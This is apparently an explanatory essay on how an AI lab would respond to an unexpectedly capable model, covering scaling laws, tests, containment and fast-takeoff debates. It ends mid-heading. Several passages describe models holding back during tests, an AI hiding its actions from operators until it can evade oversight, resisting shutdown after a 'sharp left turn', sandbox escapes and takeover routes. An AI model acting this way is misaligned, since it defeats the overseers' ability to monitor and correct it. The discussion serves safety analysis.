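# How an AI lab would respond if it unexpectedly trained a far more capable system than intended

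## What an unexpected capability jump would be

An unexpected capability jump happens when an artificial intelligence (AI) developer trains a new model and finds it far more capable than forecast, so that the plans made for the expected model no longer fit. This is most likely to happen at companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. People in the field call these companies labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

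*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named the broader difficulty the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem": dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during a model's development and after the public starts using it. The paper suggests, among other safety standards, that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model generation to the next. A lab can follow that advice only if it can predict how much more capable its next model will be.

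### How a lab makes a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not program the model's abilities directly, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six often overlapping stages, from collecting data to updating a finished product.

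The most expensive computation comes early, in pretraining. The model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Labs can forecast the results of this stage better than those of any other. They measure these results by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that loss falls along a power law as developers add data, weights and computing power. In its simplest form the law is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants. A lab trains a series of small models, fits a and b to their results, and uses the formula to predict the loss of the big run. Such laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, according to the *International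 AI Safety Report 2026*, but they are empirical and could fail at scales nobody has tried.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not establish what the model will be able to do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes research on specific abilities as much less conclusive than research on loss. When OpenAI published its own loss record in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

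After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training reinforces whatever led to high-scoring outputs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage. thezvi reads the OpenAI figures as showing that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. If so, even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed most of that progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Both can be right if pretraining creates abilities that reinforcement learning then brings within reach. In that case, a lab could create a much stronger model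 during pretraining and not find out until reinforcement learning.

Developers typically alternate between this later training and tests until the results meet their specification. A surprise would probably first appear in these tests, as a score well above the expected one. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and they are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG, uses lying as its example. If a model lies in one trial out of a hundred, the testers have strong evidence that it can lie, but if it lies in none, they still cannot rule out lying elsewhere.

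The lab then adds scaffolding, software that lets the model plan, use tools and act on a computer. Internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model, can start well before any customer sees it and involves longer and messier work than most tests do. Public release comes last, and it can also reveal abilities the lab missed. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only once a million people have it.

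### The gap between forecast and result

Whether a new model counts as an unexpected jump depends on the lab's forecast as much as on the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the organisation's estimates for models of 2024 and 2025, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If a lab plans on that trend, a model finished six months after its predecessor should manage tasks about three times as long, which would be very fast progress but no surprise. If the model instead manages tasks thirty times as long, the lab has made about seventeen months of expected progress in six, and its security, staffing and release plans, drawn up for a threefold gain, are out of date.

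There is no agreed threshold for how far a model must exceed its lab's forecast to count as an unexpected jump, and a single number would not be much use. A lab that expected anything from a twofold to a fiftyfold gain would have a poor forecast, but it might have prepared for the top of the range. Another lab with the same model and a narrower forecast would be unprepared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss record has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, which is a jump only if the company had planned on the old rate.

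A capability jump concerns one model, while an intelligence explosion is a process that lasts months or more. In an explosion, AI models help to build more capable models, which do the same in turn. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that it was starting to happen across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. Either could happen without the other, because a lab could in principle forecast each new model correctly during an explosion, and a jump could come from a run that humans designed from start to finish. But the two may well be connected, since a jump could set off an explosion, and an explosion would make old trend lines a bad guide to the next run.

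The definition also excludes abilities discovered after a model is in use. For instance, users found that asking a language model to reason step by step could make it much better at some problems, even though its weights had not changed. By the time such an ability is discovered, the lab can still restrict or withdraw the product, but it can no longer choose whether to release the model in the first place, and people outside the lab already depend on it. If the weights are downloadable, the lab cannot even withdraw the model.

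### Three cases that strain the definition

Suppose a model meets its forecast in everything except hacking, where it is years ahead. Its average score across many tests might barely move, so a lab that forecast only the average would conclude that its forecast was right. Uneven ability is normal in these systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their capabilities "jagged". Anderljung and colleagues note that particular skills, from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi, have improved quite suddenly in models whose overall performance rose smoothly, although researchers dispute how to interpret those cases. The model's hacking ability should count as a jump because the lab's release plan and the computer security that contains the model both assumed a weaker attacker. A useful forecast therefore has to cover each ability on which some plan depends.

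A capability jump limited to AI research is harder to spot from outside the lab. Customers who use the model to draft letters or fix spreadsheets might notice nothing. But the jump invalidates the lab's plan for internal deployment, because its own researchers have the most use for the new skill, and their work with it could make the next model arrive sooner and be stronger. This counts as a jump even if the lab never sells access to the model. Deciding which employees can use the model also becomes a decision about the speed of AI development.

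The most awkward case is a model whose strength appears only when users combine it with new tools. Anderljung and colleagues compare it with a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available. They list several ways to get more from a finished model, including training it further on specialised data, giving it a calculator or search engine, and using a language model to search for better instructions for a task. One workable test is whether the lab could have found the strength before release with tools that existed then. If it could, the model was already far stronger than forecast and the lab missed the jump. If the tools came later, the combined system has improved and the original forecast may have been sound. This test is harder to apply to agents, meaning systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*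 (2026) observes that their behaviour in use is hard to predict from tests before deployment, and that the usual division into development, testing and operation suits them badly.

### The decisions, in order

The lab would first have to decide whether to believe the result, since very high scores can have ordinary causes. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, the scoring program may have a bug, or the model may have found a loophole that earns marks without doing the work. To check, staff can write new problems, reword the old ones and choose tasks whose answers a person or a program can verify. A handful of verified successes on hard, new problems is enough to establish that an ability exists, but the upper limit of the model's abilities stays unknown for much longer. Tests can also understate what a model can do, because some models can tell a test from real use and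 might hold back during the test.

The lab would next have to decide whether to stop training. Labs save copies of the weights as a run proceeds, so a pause loses time and expensive computing capacity but need not destroy the work. Labs do sometimes hold training back. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported one such delay in November 2026, though that run had not yet begun. Stopping a run halfway because of results that colleagues still doubt is harder for a company. It also doesn't protect the copy that already exists. Anderljung and colleagues stress that a model can be stolen before deployment, so the lab would need to review its security at the same time.

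The lab must then decide who may use the model. Someone has to run it to study it, but use beyond testing is contested, especially for AI research. One option is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which the lab may not use the new model to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes broader legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

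The lab would have to decide whom to tell, first inside the company and then outside it. A board of directors can act only on what it learns, and it learns much of that from the managers whose project is at stake. Schuett recommends an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The lab would also have to decide whether to tell the rest of its staff, governments, rival labs and the public. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out on their own, because they know very little about the systems that companies use only internally.

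The last decision is how widely to release the model, if at all. The lab could keep it internal, offer it with added safeguards, give it to small chosen groups and widen access in steps (a staged release), or make it available to everyone. This order is idealised, since staff may already be using the model for daily work while their colleagues are still arguing over whether its scores are real.

### Degrees of containment

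Containment means keeping a model, its weights and its effects within limits the developer has set. Labs can do this more or less strictly, and each restriction they loosen adds another way for containment to fail.

| Arrangement inside the lab | Who or what can reach the model | What could newly get out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage, not running | Staff with access to the storage | The weights, through theft |
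| Isolated machine with no network | A few testers | Ideas and instructions that testers read and pass on |
| Sandbox, a closed software environment on company computers | A research team, and programs the model runs | Actions by the model, through a flaw in the sandbox |
| Monitored use by chosen teams | Staff on approved projects | Code and findings that enter other work |
| Company-wide use | Most staff, and many internal systems | The model's contribution to its own successors |

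Flaws in the sandbox are a practical problem. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident that Amodei recounts, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. However, a strictly isolated model, with no tools or network, will look weaker than the same model with both, so the safest arrangement is also the one in which the lab learns least about what the model can do. The model's text output can also have important effects outside the sandbox. If an isolated model writes out a cheaper way to train AI systems and one engineer remembers it, that knowledge has left the sandbox even though the weights have not.

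### The evidence available

No lab has disclosed a jump as large as the one considered here, so all the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments concern whether such a jump could happen. Training measurements cover past models, mostly those whose developers chose to publish. Written scenarios are informed speculation. Company policies and laws set out what a lab should do, which may differ from what it would do under pressure. Participants in exercises and interviews know that nothing real depends on their answers. Labs have already had smaller surprises that involved real decisions with real consequences, but the models were weaker, and much of what the public knows about these cases comes from the labs themselves.

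## The argument that capability could jump suddenly

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much more ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

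In Yudkowsky's typical case, a company, university or government project gets its AI to the point where it starts a chain of self-improvements that does not level off. The AI then becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, after a period that might last years or only seconds. People in the field call this a hard takeoff, or "foom". Later writers dropped parts of the story, including the self-improvement, but most versions share four premises:

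1. Small changes in method or scale can produce large changes in ability.
2. A lab can make such a change without knowing it.
3. The gain can arrive within one training run or a few weeks.
4. Rivals and the rest of society will not have adapted by then.

### Small changes with large effects

The main evidence for this premise is human evolution. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when size is all that matters. There is also no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before, as it might have if intelligence became much harder to increase at each step.

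Yudkowsky also cites the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work for less food. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. The equivalent in AI would be a new training method that gets more capability out of every chip a lab already owns.

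Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same comparison in 2022 to argue that a sudden jump in capability does not require self-improvement. Humans outstrip the other animals even though they cannot redesign their own minds. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects some team's AI to start generalizing, or applying what it has learned far outside the situations it was trained on. Humans learned to build rockets although evolution never selected them for it, and an AI might likewise master physics or bioengineering without much specific training in either. This could happen because many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately, so a model that learns them improves at many things at once.

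Soares calls this moment a "sharp left turn", and worries most that a system's good behaviour would not generalize as far as its abilities. Evolution shaped people to eat and have sex because those acts spread their genes, but people came to enjoy them for their own sake and then invented condoms. An AI trained to accept being shut down might similarly behave well until it became much more capable, and then resist. If Soares is right, a lab whose latest model is suddenly far more capable cannot rely on the safety tests that its weaker models passed. The opposite argument is that good behaviour generalizes farther than ability does. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, sets out both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and ends up mostly pessimistic.

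Byrnes also argues that a sudden jump could come from a specific discovery. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has found yet and which large language models (LLMs), the kind of model that labs now build, do not have. The evidence is again the brain. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. That one design has learned farming, science and computer programming. A person can learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without being re-engineered. Byrnes expects an AI built on the right algorithm to learn in the same way.

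The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence has any such core. He and Yudkowsky began debating the subject in late 2008, and their exchange later became a book. Hanson describes intelligence as an average over many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised modules. A system that does well across the board probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Hanson worked in AI research for nine years and never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another.

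That objection is weaker now than when Hanson made it in 2014, before general-purpose language models. Labs now train models that translate, write programs and prove theorems without building a module for each. But these models' abilities are uneven, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a single core that improves every ability together.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that humans leapt ahead of chimpanzees but thinks this is a bad guide to engineering. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, and chimpanzees gained nothing from being slightly better at science. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to make each easy improvement as soon as it becomes available, leaving few large ones to discover unexpectedly. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case proves that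 some small changes in design produce very broad ability.

I don't see how the fossil record could settle this, and Yudkowsky concedes part of the difficulty. Humans are more numerous than chimpanzees and much better at passing on what they learn, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the two species comes from the individual brain.

The comparison with human evolution shows that a modest change in design can produce wide-ranging ability, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The change from early hominids to modern humans also took millions of years.

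### Making the change without knowing it

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate the danger of not understanding one's own experiment. The physicist Enrico Fermi started the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Each added layer of uranium raised k a little. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, and had control rods in place to hold the reaction back.

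With the rods partly withdrawn, k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand. Someone who just kept adding bricks and watching the readings would have seen the count level off after each addition until k passed 1, and then keep rising.

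AI researchers in 2013 had no comparable theory of how ability responds to more computing power or better algorithms. Yudkowsky worried that a group might get exciting early results and then run the same design on a hundred thousand times as much hardware. A frontier lab could hardly do that today with its main method, since it already trains on much of the hardware it can get. But it could do something similar by trying a new method on small models and then using it in a full-sized run.

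The objection is that labs have evidence about how capable a model will be before they finish training it. They fit scaling laws to small runs, test the model during training, and know when they have changed the method. Christiano expects people to see very powerful AI coming and to invest heavily in it, which would mean more measurement and more intermediate models. Yudkowsky agrees that such an AI would probably come from a project that was trying to build one.

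The premise is more plausible if the surprise is the size of the improvement. The staff would know that they had made a change and would expect it to help, but they could badly misjudge how much. Forecasts of loss would not necessarily reveal the error, because loss is only weakly linked to particular abilities. Byrnes adds that any AI that keeps learning after training might fail a test today and work out the answer next week, so the test would not have measured the limit of its ability.

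Even Yudkowsky did not think that any particular advance was likely to set off an intelligence explosion. Earlier combinations of computing power and clever design had not done so, so the chance for the next one should be much less than 50%. The chance that some advance does so over several decades is much higher. As an invented example, if each of 70 large training runs had an independent 1% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be about half. A lab could therefore be right to expect no surprise from its next run and still have good reason to prepare for one.

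### A gain within one training run

Byrnes makes the most extreme claim about speed. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. In calendar time, that would be two years at most, and a single training run might pass both points within the same week. He also thinks training from scratch to the level of an adult human might take a couple of weeks on something like one gaming graphics card.

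Byrnes presents these numbers as guesses, based on how the AI would learn. LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. The brain-like AI would look worse than an LLM for most of its development and attract little attention.

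A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objects in a comment that a simple core does not imply quick development. The essentials of modern LLMs would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to get them working this well. Developers might combine the new method with LLMs, which would spread the gain over a longer period. Byrnes responds to the general point about long development in a note added in July 2026. He thinks the many small improvements to LLMs come largely from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, and that a brain-like AI would not share this dependence.

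Christiano would ask why such an AI should gain all its advantages only after it reaches human level, when developers can add speed, size and extra copies earlier to make up for whatever it still lacks. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets the AI become impressive but then holds it back through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. His challenge is fair, but it would be hard to think of a bottleneck in a method that nobody has invented.

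Byrnes's argument also depends on LLMs stalling, and later events count against that. He expected LLMs to remain research aids, comparable to search engines, but by September 2026 Amodei was describing recursive self-improvement as already starting across the industry. A much more efficient method than LLMs could still exist, but it would now arrive when LLMs are far stronger than Byrnes expected, and LLMs might be what finds it.

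### When AI does the research

The other route to a fast gain is feedback, in which AI improves the software that makes AI. A simple model shows when progress would speed up and when it would slow down. Let E be the total research effort on AI software so far, and S the capability of that software. Suppose each doubling of E gives r doublings of S, so S is proportional to E^r. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so E grows at a rate proportional to S.

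For S to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). After that doubling, the next one requires 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast. The time for each doubling is therefore the time for the last one multiplied by

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

If r = 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last (a factor of 2^(−1/6)). If r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long (a factor of 2^(3/7)).

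| First doubling takes six months | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 55 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as the software approaches its limits.

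The model gives less support to a jump within weeks than people often assume. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, a lab that expected steady growth would see 2.1 doublings in the first year instead of the two it had forecast, and might not notice the difference. After three years it would have seen about nine doublings instead of six. Feedback alone could produce a jump within weeks only if r were far above 1 or the first doubling were already very short.

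Researchers' estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) gives the example of a lab that halves the computation needed to train a given model every year. Each halving counts as one doubling of software capability. If the lab's cumulative research effort also doubled in that year, r is 1. If the effort grew by half, r is about 1.7, and if it tripled, r is about 0.6. But it is not obvious how to measure effort, which could be the number of researchers, their pay or the chips they use for experiments. A lab also benefits from ideas that others publish. In addition, past data come mostly from human researchers, and r might change when AI takes over the work.

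A more basic objection is that the model leaves out experiments. Researchers test ideas by training AI systems, which takes chips, and better software does not produce more chips. If a fifth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even researchers who thought infinitely fast could finish it only five times faster. Hanson goes further and suspects that most progress in software comes from cheaper hardware, because good ideas have to wait until computers can run them.

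Better software partly relieves this bottleneck. If a model takes half as much computation to train, the same chips can train twice as many models, and better researchers would waste fewer experiments. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that in a hard takeoff an AI can make large gains with the computing power it has or can rent, without waiting for new chip factories. But some ideas work on small models and fail on big ones, so a lab would still need some slow, expensive experiments at full size. An r above 1 in the simple model may therefore not be enough for growth to accelerate in practice.

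The feedback could matter even if AI automated only part of AI research. Davidson sets a danger threshold at AI that triples the pace of a lab's software progress relative to 2020–23. Training requirements that used to halve every twelve months would then halve every four, an eightfold gain in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with no extra computation, and thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks to reach that pace. He recommends that labs pause at a twofold speed-up unless they have strong protections in place, but warns that this lower threshold would be little use if progress accelerated very suddenly.

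### Steady trends with sudden effects

A lab can also be surprised when capability is improving at its usual rate. Many tasks have value only when complete, and many safeguards work only against attackers below a certain level of ability. Capability can therefore rise steadily with almost no effect until the system can complete the task or defeat the safeguard.

Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90% of the time. The lab may have predicted each tenfold drop in the error rate exactly, but a customer would still see the model go from useless to reliable.

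On real tasks, the change would usually be less abrupt, because a model can notice a mistake and fix it. A lab that tracked the error rate on single steps could also have predicted the change. It is most likely to surprise a lab that tracks only whether the whole job gets done, since that lab's records would show a long run of failures beforehand.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky considered an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would expect to be caught, so even if it had aims of its own, it would have reason to behave well. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would not. The operators would have seen only good behaviour until then, and might have concluded that their methods were working. This example requires a misaligned model. A simpler example is a sandbox with a single flaw that is hard to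 find, which contains every model until one is good enough at hacking to find it.

Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay about an earlier model of Davidson's, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises steeply but without sudden jumps. In that model, about three years separate AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, from AI that could do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. At that pace, a lab that was wrong by only six months about when its AI would defeat a safeguard might have no replacement ready.

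### Whether rivals would have caught up

Hanson and Christiano disagree with Yudkowsky most strongly about the world outside the lab. Hanson has always found it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and that the economy will then grow much faster. But he finds it implausible that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could improve much faster than everyone else combined, since the rest of the world is also trying to innovate. A team that finds an improvement usually sells it, which pays for further work and lets others build on it. Keeping the improvement secret means giving up that income.

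Hanson compares the idea of a single project inventing superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. A person who heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Yudkowsky treats this as a question about how easily improvements spread. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's in 2013 because it could import knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind. AI projects would resemble the chimpanzees if they kept research secret and their systems were too different to share improvements. If returns on self-improvement were also high enough, a seven-day lead could grow until the leading AI could shut down its competitors. Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting this outcome, but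 said Hanson's argument and the progress of open-source chess programs had made him take the alternative more seriously.

Christiano argues against a sudden jump on economic grounds. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker but still enormously profitable one. By the time the strongest system appears, weaker ones should already be everywhere, and governments, companies and rival AIs should have used up many of the easy opportunities to gain power. Christiano made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

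That test counts some very fast changes as slow. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, describes a case where AI can replace human labour and its output triples every year. Over four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, and with some growth in human output the economy more than doubles. A year later, AI produces three times as much as humans, so the total has doubled again, from twice human output to four times. This passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, with about four years' notice. The commenter also raises their probability of a fast takeoff, which would fail the test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

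Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that an early version can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of its effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor worked, it was just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction (k = 1) and produced no useful power. Regulation and slow adoption could also keep weaker AI from changing much before stronger AI arrives. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI he predicts to skip the intermediate stage entirely, because its developers would gain more by improving it than by selling it.

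The past few years look more like Christiano's picture, with several companies selling models of similar strength and each model following a weaker one. But this record covers only released models. If a lab makes faster progress internally but keeps releasing models at the same interval, each release will seem like a bigger leap to outsiders than to the staff. If it stops releasing its best models, rivals and governments will have nothing to adapt to.

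### What a jump requires and what a takeover requires

An unexpected capability jump inside one lab requires far fewer assumptions than the full argument. Some change in method or scale must have a larger effect than the lab forecast, and the effect must arrive before the lab can revise its plans. Even a gradual gain can meet these conditions. If a lab trains a model for four months and tests the relevant ability only at the end, a gain spread evenly over that period will still come as a surprise. The model can be well short of superintelligence, and it need not have improved itself or have aims of its own.

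The lab also doesn't need a lead over its rivals to be surprised. Christiano argues that somebody could have built a slightly weaker model first, but this lab may have skipped that step by changing its method and its scale at the same time. If a rival had a similar model, the surprise would be less dangerous to the world and the lab might find it easier to believe its own test results, but the lab's plans would be just as out of date.

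A takeover of the world depends on rivals and society having failed to adapt. It also requires a way to turn intelligence into power, and this is the part of Yudkowsky's 2013 account that now looks weakest. In that account, the AI predicts the structures of proteins, orders custom ones from laboratories by email, and uses them to build microscopic factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since become good enough at predicting protein structures to replace some laboratory methods, but no such factories have followed. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised tool that does not make plans, so this does not rule out a general AI carrying out all the steps, but it does show that predicting protein structures is not enough.

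Finally, an AI or a person must want to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to want this by default, for reasons that have little to do with how fast it became capable. Davidson warns that people could also use AI to take power. A lab with a safe and obedient AI workforce, whose output exceeded that of millions of top experts, could gain huge amounts of power illegitimately. The AI would then be doing what its developers asked, and other employees would be best placed to stop them if they knew about the plan.

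## What measurements say about jumps and warning signs

A jump is a departure from a trend, so measuring one requires knowing the trend. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes a survey in which the research group AI Impacts measured jumps in older technologies. The researchers took a simple quantity, such as the size of the largest ship, and worked out how fast it had been growing. They then calculated how many years of progress at that rate a single advance represented. If the record length for ships had been growing by 2 metres a year, a new ship 60 metres longer than the previous record would count as 30 years of progress.

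The survey covered more than thirty trends and found ten events that each clearly delivered over a century of progress at once, plus 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. The largest jump was in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, where nuclear weapons brought an increase that would have taken about 7,000 years at the previous rate.

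The AI Impacts survey shows that very large jumps in technology happen occasionally, so a lab can't rule one out by assuming that technology always advances smoothly. But these counts don't give the odds of a jump in AI, because AI Impacts searched for suspected jumps and its list therefore contains more of them than a random sample of technologies would. A jump by this measure also need not surprise anyone, since the builders of the *Great Eastern* knew the ship's length before they started building it.

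Whether a system looks like a jump also depends on which quantity is measured. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online debate about AI forecasting, one participant estimated that ordinary progress would have matched GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, within another year or two. That is a tiny jump by AI Impacts' standard. Another participant replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score for predicting text.

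### Sudden abilities and sudden scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues studied jumps in particular skills. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, the small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

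Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct choice first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, simply by scoring them more harshly.

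For example, a test might have 100 sums, each with a ten-digit answer, and give a point only if all ten digits are right. If errors in different digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 10.7 |
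| 90% | 34.9 |
| 100% | 100 |

The model improves by the same amount at every step, but most of the rise in its score comes at the end. A lab whose last two models got 50% and 60% of digits right could easily have seen two scores of zero and concluded that it was making no progress. It could have avoided this mistake by counting correct digits, or by testing the models on 10,000 sums, of which they would have got about 10 and 60 right.

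Schaeffer and colleagues' result is good news for a lab that wants a warning, because it means that many apparent jumps are gradual when measured with the right partial score. But that score is much easier to find after an ability has appeared than before. The practical effects can still be sudden, as with the 1,000-step job in the previous section.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss gives a model partial credit for every word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the overall loss is the average across all tokens in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50%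 would have a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.92 at 40%.

In November 2026, OpenAI published this number for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released that same month. By Raschka's definition, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token rose from about 40% to about 47% between those two models. An unreleased OpenAI model has a loss of 0.732, or about 48%.

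The recent fall drew attention because of its speed. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the record, one up to February 2026 and one for the months since. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 on the second. A drop of 0.14, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, would take more than six years at the first rate and about eleven months at the second. A lab that had scheduled its security work by the first rate would be more than five years behind.

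The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times the old rate, depending on how one fits the trend. The later trend line also covers less than a year.

More computing power alone would not easily explain a sevenfold change. Under the simple scaling law L = a·C^(−b), a lab that multiplies its computation by the same factor every year cuts its loss by the same percentage every year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast, a lab that had been quadrupling its computation each year would have to multiply it by 4^7, or about 16,000, each year instead. No company has enough chips for that. Either OpenAI improved its methods or data, or its earlier pretraining runs had hardly been growing.

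### Why the loss fell faster

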